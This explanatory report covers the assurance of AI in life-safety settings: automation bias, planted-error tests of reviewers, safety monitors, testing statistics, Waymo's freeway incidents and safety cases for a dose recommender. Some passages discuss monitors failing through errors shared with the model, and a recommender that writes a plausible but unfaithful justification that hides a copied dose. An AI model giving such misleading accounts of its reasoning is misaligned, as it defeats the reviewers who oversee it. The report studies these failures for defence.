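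The FDA's main worry is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The risk is greater in urgent situations because the doctor has less time to consider other information. The same reasoning applies to cockpits, although the FDA's rule does not cover them.

### FOR-DEC AI

FOR-DEC AI, the cockpit assistant, is designed for decisions under pressure. It is named after a six-step decision-making method for crews: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Ryan reports that EASA selected the assistant as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to its first "AI Olympics".

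Suppose a passenger on a flight over the sea has a suspected heart attack. The system might list the aircraft's fuel and the weather under facts, two airports under options, and the nearer airport's short, wet runway under risks. Pilots can check separate entries like these more easily than a paragraph that ends by recommending an airport.

Kairos Aeroespacial's *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, a pitch to partners and investors, lists medical incidents, engine failures and smoke as uses for the system. Pilots may have several minutes to check the entries during a medical diversion, but they may not when there is smoke in the cockpit. The company says it validated the system in an A350 flight simulator, but the pitch contains no results.

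A useful simulator test would plant a wrong fact, such as a runway length of 2,800 metres instead of 1,800. The developer could then compare how many crews notice the error when using FOR-DEC AI with how many notice it in ordinary briefing material. The test should also include a cue that the system cannot detect, such as a burning smell that gets stronger. IFALPA's *AI in Civil Aviation* warns that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses, and a test limited to the screen would miss this.

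### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A large 2023 experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw an AI's predictions for some patients, and about half of the clinicians also saw chest X-ray heatmaps meant to explain those predictions.

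The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One version, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, so clinicians had a clue that something was wrong. Without any AI, they were right 73% of the time. This is how the predictions changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

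| AI predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased AI. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may not have helped.

Written reasoning is easier to understand than a heatmap, which might make errors easier to notice, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with correct advice, even though all the doctors had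 been trained to use AI.

This trial shows that doctors can miss errors in a language model's advice, but it does not show whether written reasoning makes them miss more. To test that, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong answers with and without the reasoning. The trial was also small, and its doctors diagnosed written cases. A pharmacist checking an enoxaparin dose has an easier task, because the label gives the correct dose.

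EASA points out that people can also trust a system too little. A pharmacist who has seen several bad recommendations may start to reject good ones. EASA concludes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Regulators have no settled way to answer that question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a workshop paper, expects some tests under laws such as the AI Act to resemble ordinary software audits, for instance checks of documentation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the testing of human oversight as part of a broader challenge in governing AI. A hospital can at least measure the result directly by planting errors and counting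 how many its reviewers stop:

catch rate = planted errors that reviewers stop ÷ planted errors that reviewers see

Airport security software tests screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A hospital could test pharmacists in a similar way by putting wrong recommendations for invented patients into their normal queue. It would have to make sure no planted order could reach a real patient, even if the pharmacist approved it. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which orders are false.

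The planted errors should differ in how much the reasoning record reveals:

| Planted error | How the record could affect review |
|---|---|
| The record gives a clearance of 22.8 but concludes with two injections a day | Helps, because the contradiction is visible |
| The record uses the creatinine from March | Helps if it shows the date; otherwise the calculation looks sound |
| The record applies the heart attack dose to a clot | Helps a reviewer who knows the label |
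| The record omits a nurse's note about heavy bleeding | May distract, because every sentence in it is correct |

The hospital should report separately how often reviewers catch contradictions and how often they catch omissions. If they catch 95% of the contradictions and 25% of the omissions, a combined rate of 60% hides their poor detection of omissions, which is the more dangerous weakness. The hospital should also count how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, because a pharmacist who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

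The hospital can learn what the record contributes by randomly showing it with half of the planted errors and hiding it with the rest. This requires a fairly large sample, because with 100 errors in each half, catch rates of 70% and 60% could easily differ by chance. The time each review takes also matters, because pharmacists may read a long record carefully during a test and skip it on a busy afternoon.

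Reviewers who catch most errors in a test may miss more of them in real work if real errors are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A hospital that tests its pharmacists by planting an error in every tenth order may therefore overestimate how well they would catch an error that occurs once in 1,000 orders. It can plant fewer errors and run the test for longer, or keep planting them permanently so that pharmacists stay used to seeing errors.

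### How a safety monitor works

An automatic limit applies the same check to every output, so fatigue and persuasion don't affect it. Engineers call this a safety monitor, and it works best when it is much simpler than the AI it checks. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers two forms. In one, a detector detects a problem and switches control away from the AI. In the other, a supervision function constrains the system's behaviour to stay within safe limits.

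ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM International, describes the switching arrangement and calls it run-time assurance. For a drone that a neural network steers, it would work like this:

1. The network proposes a course.
2. The monitor checks whether the drone is about to break a limit, such as a minimum height.
3. If it is not, a switch passes the network's commands to the controls.
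4. If it is, the switch passes control to a simpler recovery function, which might level the drone and make it climb.

Developers then need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but can accept weaker evidence for the network. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that with such designs, developers can justify high confidence in a whole system while assuming little about its AI. They compare this to how engineers have used off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

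This approach works only if engineers define safety precisely enough for the monitor to recognise an error, with a limit such as "stay above 50 metres" rather than an instruction such as "fly sensibly". The weaker evidence for the network is therefore acceptable only for hazards covered by such limits. The 50-metre limit, for example, does not prevent a drone from flying into a taller building.

### A dose cap for enoxaparin

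The simplest monitor for the recommender would be a cap on the total dose in 24 hours. Three possible caps would deal differently with the overdose from the earlier example, 120 mg a day for the woman of 82 with a clearance of 22.8:

| Maximum in 24 hours | Data the monitor needs | Result for her order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | Drug and dose | Passes | Blocks the correct 240 mg for a 120 kg patient with healthy kidneys |
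| 2 mg/kg | Also weight | Passes, exactly at the limit | A wrong weight can raise the limit |
| 2 mg/kg, or 1 mg/kg if clearance is below 30 | Also age, sex and creatinine | Blocked | An old creatinine value can raise the limit |

The 200 mg cap would still be useful against gross errors, such as a misplaced zero that results in an order for 600 mg, and it depends on almost nothing that could be wrong. Only the third cap prevents the overdose in the example, but it needs much of the same patient data as the recommender.

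A single fault in shared data can defeat both safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the recommender and the monitor both use her creatinine from March, both calculate a clearance of 34.2, and the overdose passes. If her chart gives her weight as 80 kg, the recommender orders 160 mg a day and the monitor calculates a limit of 160 mg. A pharmacist who relies on the same chart adds little protection, so developers can't multiply the three failure rates to estimate the chance that all three fail.

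The monitor should therefore get its data by a different route. It could query the laboratory directly, reject results older than two days, and compare the weight in the chart with a reading from the hospital bed's scale. Each addition makes the monitor more complicated and gives developers more to verify.

Components that each work correctly can also cause harm in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a system failure and warn that engineers often cause it by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Suppose the emergency department gives the woman 60 mg at 14:00 and records it in its own software. At 16:00 the recommender correctly orders 60 mg once a day, and the monitor approves the order because it has no record of the earlier injection. She receives 120 mg within two hours. The monitor therefore needs a list of every injection she has received, whichever department gave it.

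A cap also doesn't catch doses that are too low. If the system orders 45 mg for her by mistake, the order passes and her clot may grow. A minimum dose would solve that problem, but neither limit detects active bleeding, an allergy or an order for the wrong patient. The hospital needs another check or a human reviewer for each of those hazards.

### What a reasoning record adds to a monitor

The monitor should not rely on the recommender's reasoning, because if it took the clearance from the record, a wrong value there would make both fail. But it can compare the record with its own data. If the record gives a clearance of 34.2 and the laboratory's latest result is 22.8, the monitor can send the order to a pharmacist even if the dose is within the limit. This requires a record with fixed fields, since a program that interprets free text would bring back the translation errors described earlier.

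Records also help developers find out why orders were blocked. If the monitor blocks 40 enoxaparin orders in a month and 35 of their records use an outdated creatinine value, the developer can investigate that first. The cause could still be something else if the records don't reflect how the system made its decisions, so the developer should test the explanation by supplying current values and counting how many of the orders change.

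Reviewing orders that passed is just as important. A pharmacist may notice a record that treats a patient with active bleeding as an ordinary case, an error the cap would never block. The hospital can then add a limit for bleeding. Human review can extend what the monitor covers, but only after someone notices the first case.

### Where the system goes when the monitor blocks it

A safety monitor needs something safe to switch to. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a train fails safely by stopping, and the operator then takes it out of service. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and the woman's treatment cannot simply stop either.

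Under the dosing rules, the 82-year-old woman's first injection is 60 mg whether she needs one or two a day, so a hospital could allow that injection and require a pharmacist to settle the frequency before the next one is due. This works only if the frequency is the only problem. If the monitor has found conflicting weights for her, even the first injection may be the wrong dose, and someone has to resolve the conflict before she gets it.

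Handing control to a person is safe only if that person is ready to take it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not recover from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died. The designers had planned for the pilots to take over, but they had only a few minutes to understand a confusing situation. Uber's operator in Tempe was even less ready to take over, because she was not watching the road.

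The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still work. A car that brakes for an obstacle needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres at 50 km/h and 69 metres at 100 km/h. A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 30 metres away would prevent a collision at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

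Acting earlier causes more false alarms, which can be dangerous if they make a car brake hard. They can also lead people to weaken the monitor, as Uber did when it added the one-second delay. Developers should therefore set maximum rates for both false alarms and missed hazards, and test the monitor against both.

The formula assumes that the monitor already has the distance to the obstacle, which in a car may come from another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of protection, in which a monitor that uses AI to perceive the road would have a simpler or different monitor of its own, and the innermost monitors would contain no AI. A radar unit that measures distance without classifying objects could be one of these innermost monitors. It might trigger braking for a harmless metal sign, but it would not need to recognise a pedestrian to do so for one.

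### Oversight with no human present

EASA's proposed Issue 03 would extend this idea to Level 3 operations, in which people may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft proposes two kinds of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. Both are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

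Remote oversight depends heavily on alerts. If the system does not detect that it is in trouble, the remote pilot receives no alert and has no reason to intervene. When an alert arrives, the pilot first has to work out what is happening. A short record of the facts, options and risks could make this faster, but an aircraft with only ten seconds left needs an automatic recovery function anyway.

When an automatic monitor takes over oversight from a pilot, a simple design is easier to verify, but it covers only the hazards on its list, while a good pilot can notice a danger that nobody listed. A monitor with enough AI to notice such dangers would need its own safety evidence, and it might share blind spots with the system it supervises if developers trained both on similar data. The most defensible design probably combines a simple monitor for known hazards with strict limits on where the aircraft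 may fly, which reduce the number of unknown hazards it can meet. For example, a cargo drone has far fewer ways to hurt someone over open water than over a city.

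## How many test cases a life-safety target needs

Safety monitors and reviewers reduce the rate of dangerous errors, but a regulator will want to know by how much. Developers usually measure this by testing the system on many cases and counting the errors. Stricter targets require more cases, and the strictest require more than any feasible test could include.

### The arithmetic of an error-free test

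Suppose the enoxaparin recommender may make a dangerous error in at most one case in 10,000, and the developer runs it on n charts without finding one. If its true error rate is p, the chance of getting every chart right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants n to be large enough that a system with an error rate right at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

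Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Highest tolerable error rate | Cases needed if no errors occur | Cases needed if one error occurs | Time to collect the error-free cases at 20 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 5 months |
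| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 4 years |

These numbers give what statisticians call 95% confidence. The chance that a passing system meets the target also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test, so it need not be 95%.

If the recommender makes a dangerous error and the developer fixes it, the fixed recommender is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it didn't. Strictly, the count of test cases should therefore start again from zero.

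### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

The usual target for catastrophic failures in aviation is less than one in a billion hours. To show that a system meets it, engineers would need to run the system for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure, about 115,000 years (a billion hours), because they use a weaker criterion. With no other information, a system that has run for a billion hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another billion without failing.

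In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered several ways to shorten the test. One is to find and fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer.

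Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing can't confirm that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

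Systems that act rarely can be tested to the same standard much faster. A flight control computer may process ten inputs a second, so even a short flight gives it many thousands of chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. A dose recommender is more like the second system, since each patient needs only a few decisions. The kidney check from the earlier example, which may fail at most 0.2% of the time when needed, would have to block 1,497 overdoses in a row. The small clinic needs the check once every two years, so reaching that number there would take about 3,000 years, but a test computer could run the cases in minutes.

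The harder part is then knowing the right answer to every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test software and the answer key now mattered more. They still thought some targets could not be demonstrated before a system was in use, but they rejected a single numerical limit for all software.

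IEC 61508 has the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, its strictest level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers need to test a system less when they know how it works, and they can use Bayesian statistics to calculate how much less. They start with a prior, the probability they assign to a claim before the test, and update it with the test results.

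Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system will keep running without a failure, as judged by an observer with no prior information. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure therefore has about a 9% chance of running another 100,000 without one.

Suppose engineers have examined the design thoroughly and are 95% sure that it contains no dangerous fault. After the same 10,000 hours, the chance of running another 100,000 without a failure is at least 96%, even under the worst assumption about how often a remaining fault would cause one. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning to argue that, with this much prior confidence, n hours without a failure can support a prediction for about 10n more. They suggest testing long enough to justify the first year of operation,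 when few copies are in use, and relying on that year's experience to justify the next. The first users take on more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the estimated risk is acceptable throughout.

Most of that 96% comes from the engineers' belief, before the test, that there was at most a 5% chance the system would ever fail. The test mainly rules out faults that would have appeared within 10,000 hours. If the engineers were wrong to be 95% sure, the prediction for the next 100,000 hours is wrong too.

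Engineers can read the rules in the enoxaparin system's rule engine and check them with a solver, so the engine can support a strong prior, but 95% is still partly a guess. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

Nobody can examine a large language model's design in the same way, and its developer's past success adds little assurance. If a company's last ten products all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11 in 12, or 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities.

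### What checking the record adds

A check on each decision can make the target easier to reach. Suppose the recommender makes a dangerous error once in 100 cases and the target is still once in 10,000. A reviewer who reads the reasoning records, or a program that checks them, must catch 99% of the dangerous errors. By the rule of three, the developer can show this with about 300 dangerous errors, if the check catches all of them.

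That is about a hundredth of the 29,956 cases needed without the check, but the developer saves work only by planting errors. Waiting for the recommender to make 299 real errors, at a rate of one in 100 cases, would take about 29,900 cases, almost as many as without the check. Planted errors, however, may be easier to catch than real ones.

The recommender's own error rate is uncertain too. If the developer estimated it from 10 errors in 1,000 charts, the true rate could plausibly be 1.7%. The check would then have to catch 99.4% of the errors, and the developer would need to test it on about 500 errors to show that it does.

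Records can also save work by revealing bad methods before they cause bad results. Suppose the recommender sometimes copies a previous dose, and one copied dose in ten is dangerous. To show that copying causes fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 cases, the developer only has to show that the recommender copies in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the records always showed when the recommender had copied a dose, 2,995 records without any copying would be enough.

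Reasoning traces are often less faithful than that. If they mention copying only 30% of the time, as in the earlier example with the old orders, the developer needs almost 10,000 records. These figures also cover only one bad method, and to calculate them the developer has to know how often it leads to a dangerous dose.

### Errors that the model and its checker share

Multiplying the recommender's error rate by the checker's miss rate gives the rate of undetected errors only if that miss rate applies to the errors the recommender actually makes. If it does, a recommender that errs once in 100 cases and a checker that misses one error in 100 together let through one error in 10,000 cases, which meets the target.

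Suppose the recommender and the checker are both language models and share a blind spot. An American hospital writes 12 March as 03/12, but both models read it as 3 December and treat a nine-month-old kidney result as current. If 5% of the recommender's dangerous errors come from this blind spot, the checker misses all of them, and the combined error rate can't fall below 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. That is five times the target, even if the checker catches every other error. Adding a third model that reads the date the same way would not lower this minimum.

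A test with planted errors could miss this blind spot. If the developer never thought to plant an ambiguous date, the checker might catch all 299 errors and pass. A random sample of 59 real errors would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the blind spot, and the recommender would make that many errors in about 5,900 cases. A developer can therefore use planted errors to measure the catch rate for known types of error, but needs a sample of real errors to look for unknown types.

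Models can fail together even without a specific blind spot, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 10% of charts are difficult, and each of two models errs on one in ten difficult charts but never on an easy one. Each model then has an overall error rate of 1%. Even if their errors on the difficult charts are independent, both models err on 0.1% of all charts, ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall rates. Littlewood and Strigini gave this explanation for separately written programs, and it also applies to a pharmacist who struggles with the same confusing charts as the AI.

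Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

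*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. When models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. Both findings are a problem for using one leading model to review another's reasoning records.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a checker would miss. If the checker is also wrong on 20% of the questions the recommender gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it misses 12% of the recommender's errors. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier and did not test dosing from patient charts, so a hospital has to measure the overlap on its own cases. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the two models' errors are independent, and to prefer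 a checker of a different kind, such as a rule engine.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Few AI systems that make life-safety decisions have as much public operating data as Waymo's taxis. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common.

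IIHS, an outside American research institute funded by car insurers, has reached similar conclusions from an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, though only 35% fewer of the latter in San Francisco. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it examined.

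This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is below about 11 per billion, roughly the same as for human drivers. To show that driverless cars have a tenth of the human rate, a company would need about three billion miles without a fatal crash.

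On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway operations on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard" to public safety because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides everywhere.

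The crash figures and the regulator's finding can both be right. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, so the incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A car that drives past road workers without hitting them has still put them in danger, and a regulator should be able to act before someone dies.

The 82% figure also doesn't measure how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, let alone in freeway construction zones, because the human crash rate it uses excludes freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had been allowed on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

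An average over many miles can also hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 100,000 includes a closed work zone, and the cars wrongly enter one in ten of these zones. Over 271 million miles, they would enter about 270. If one entry in 50 injured someone, this would add about five crashes to the roughly 180 in Waymo's record, and the reduction would still be about 82%.

The three cars on Route 101 are also a case of common-cause failure. If one car misreads a row of cones, others with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, whereas a second human driver may read the cones correctly. A fleet can therefore put road workers in danger several times in one night. For the same reason, three cars that pass the same closure correctly are weaker evidence than one car that passes three different closures.

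Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. The department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If "reliably" meant failing at fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo could show this by testing the cars at 299 varied closures without any entries. It could probably build that many on a test track or in a simulator, but the test would be convincing only if the closures included the confusing layouts that real road crews leave.

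### How test cases can misrepresent real use

The rule of three assumes that developers draw their test cases at random from the situations the system will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this requires an accurate description of how people will use the system, and that using it haphazardly for a while is no substitute.

The right mix of test cases depends on where the recommender is used. Suppose it makes a dangerous error for one in 1,000 patients with a clearance below 30, and for nobody else. In a hospital where 2% of patients have a clearance that low, the overall error rate is 2 in 100,000, well within the target. On a kidney ward where 40% do, the rate is 4 in 10,000, four times the target. An error-free test at the hospital would therefore be weak evidence that the recommender meets the target on the kidney ward.

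A developer can deal with this by testing important groups separately. For patients with a clearance below 30, that takes 29,956 error-free charts. These could be hard to find, since 30,000 randomly chosen charts from the first hospital would include only about 600 from this group. If all 600 are error-free, the developer can claim an error rate below about one in 200 for the group.

A test set can also contain fewer independent cases than its size suggests. If a developer makes 30,000 charts by changing the names and weights in 300 originals, a model that handles an original correctly will probably handle its copies correctly too. For errors that depend on how a doctor writes notes, the test is closer to 300 cases than 30,000. Hospital records have a similar problem when the same patient appears many times.

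Cleaning the test data can remove the cases that matter. Developers often drop charts on which experts disagree, because they have no agreed answer to compare the output with, but those charts tend to be the difficult ones. If experts disagree on 3% of charts and the recommender makes a dangerous error on one in 50 of those, they account for 6 dangerous errors in 10,000 cases, and a test that excludes them finds none of these errors.

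Errors in the answer key can be equally misleading. If the developer calculates the answer key from the faulty hospital specification in the first section, every overdose that specification causes counts as a success. Before running a large test, the developer should have pharmacists work out the doses for a few hundred charts directly from the drug label. The charts should include enough patients from each group with its own dosing rule.

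## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

An assessor deciding whether a hospital may use the enoxaparin recommender might have an error rate, results from faithfulness experiments, a solver's proof and a count of the mistakes reviewers caught. These show different things, so the assessor can't just add them up. Engineers combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

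### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the recommender is safe enough for adults with a clot on this hospital's medical wards". Developers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. It also relies on assumptions, for instance that the test charts resemble those of the patients on the wards. The result can be very long; Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

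Two of the road standards described earlier call for such arguments. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and allows much freedom in choosing the evidence, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI component.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a procedure for producing an argument about the AI component. The procedure has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template argument. In one example, a car must locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. Developers turn this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. *Ergo,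 SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, and mainly models that learn from labelled examples before use. It assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, so a developer could complete all six stages using the faulty hospital specification from the first section. The safety case for the whole system therefore has to include evidence that those requirements are correct.

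### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

In many safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible. If developers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, they also need evidence that the list is complete. Where they can't close such a gap, they should acknowledge it.

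Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss is:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. A weight near zero means the evidence is almost worthless.

Suppose a pharmacist tests the claim that the recommender's reasoning records are faithful by reading 100 of them, and finds them sensible. If a faithful system would pass this test 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 80%, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 1.7, or 0.06. Now suppose the developer lowers the clearance from 35 to 25 in 1,000 charts, and the record and the dose change together every time. If a faithful system would pass this test 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 5%, the weight is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or 0.89.

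These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that two reviewers who tried the method on a Google DeepMind safety case said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that they could not use its outputs directly.

A defeater is a recorded reason why an argument might fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak to support the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which a developer or assessor attaches a doubt to one point in the argument. Until someone resolves the doubt, that point and every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim,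 count as unsupported. If the doubt proves justified, the developers must change the case or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the doubt proves unfounded, it stays on file with the reasons it was rejected, so the next assessor can see them.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently. They propose a standard card that includes who raised the doubt, what prompted it, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after the remedy, and what should prompt another review.

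### A short case for the dose recommender

In another version of the recommender, the language model chooses the dose itself. A second language model, the checker, compares each reasoning record with the drug label and stops the order if it finds an error. The target is again at most one dangerous dose in 10,000 orders.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | On the medical wards, at most one enoxaparin order in 10,000 gives an adult with a clot a dangerous dose |
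| Claim 1 | The recommender suggests a dangerous dose in at most one order in 100 |
| Evidence for claim 1 | 10 dangerous errors in 1,700 randomly chosen charts |
| Claim 2 | By reading the reasoning record, the checker stops at least 99% of dangerous doses |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The checker stopped all 299 dangerous doses in a test with planted errors |
| Argument | If the checker misses at most 1 in 100 of the dangerous doses, at most 1 order in 10,000 is dangerous |
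| Assumptions | The test charts resemble the wards' patients, and nurses give the dose in the order |

The evidence gives 95% confidence in each claim. Because either could be wrong, confidence in both together may be as low as 90%. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in both should ask for larger tests.

An assessor could challenge claim 2 by arguing that the record is unfaithful. The checker can find an error only if the record shows it. If the recommender copies an old order and then writes a plausible justification, the checker may find nothing wrong. The planted-error test did not cover this case, because the developer wrote the faulty records so that each contained a visible error.

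To answer this defeater, the developer needs to test the records on dangerous doses that the recommender itself produced, for instance after someone planted an old order in the chart. To support the 99% figure, the records of 299 such doses would all have to reveal the error. Without this evidence, the assessor should give the record no credit. That leaves only claim 1, which allows an error rate 100 times the target. The developer could then add a safeguard, such as a rule engine that calculates the dose from the laboratory's data without using the record. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a runtime monitor as one response to a confirmed defeater.

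The second defeater is that a premise is outdated. A faithful record may contain the woman's creatinine from March, and the checker, which receives only the record and the label, has no access to this morning's result. The developer could answer with logs of the age of the creatinine value behind each order, and with tests on charts where a newer result is hard to find. Without this evidence, the assessor can restrict the system to patients with a kidney result from the last two days. An ordinary program should enforce this limit by querying the laboratory and passing that result to the recommender.

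A restriction has to block the sequence of events that leads to harm, as Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED*, a proposed method for making deployment decisions from evidence. If the hospital used the recommender on only one ward in ten, fewer patients would receive overdoses based on old results, but each patient on those wards would face the same risk as before.

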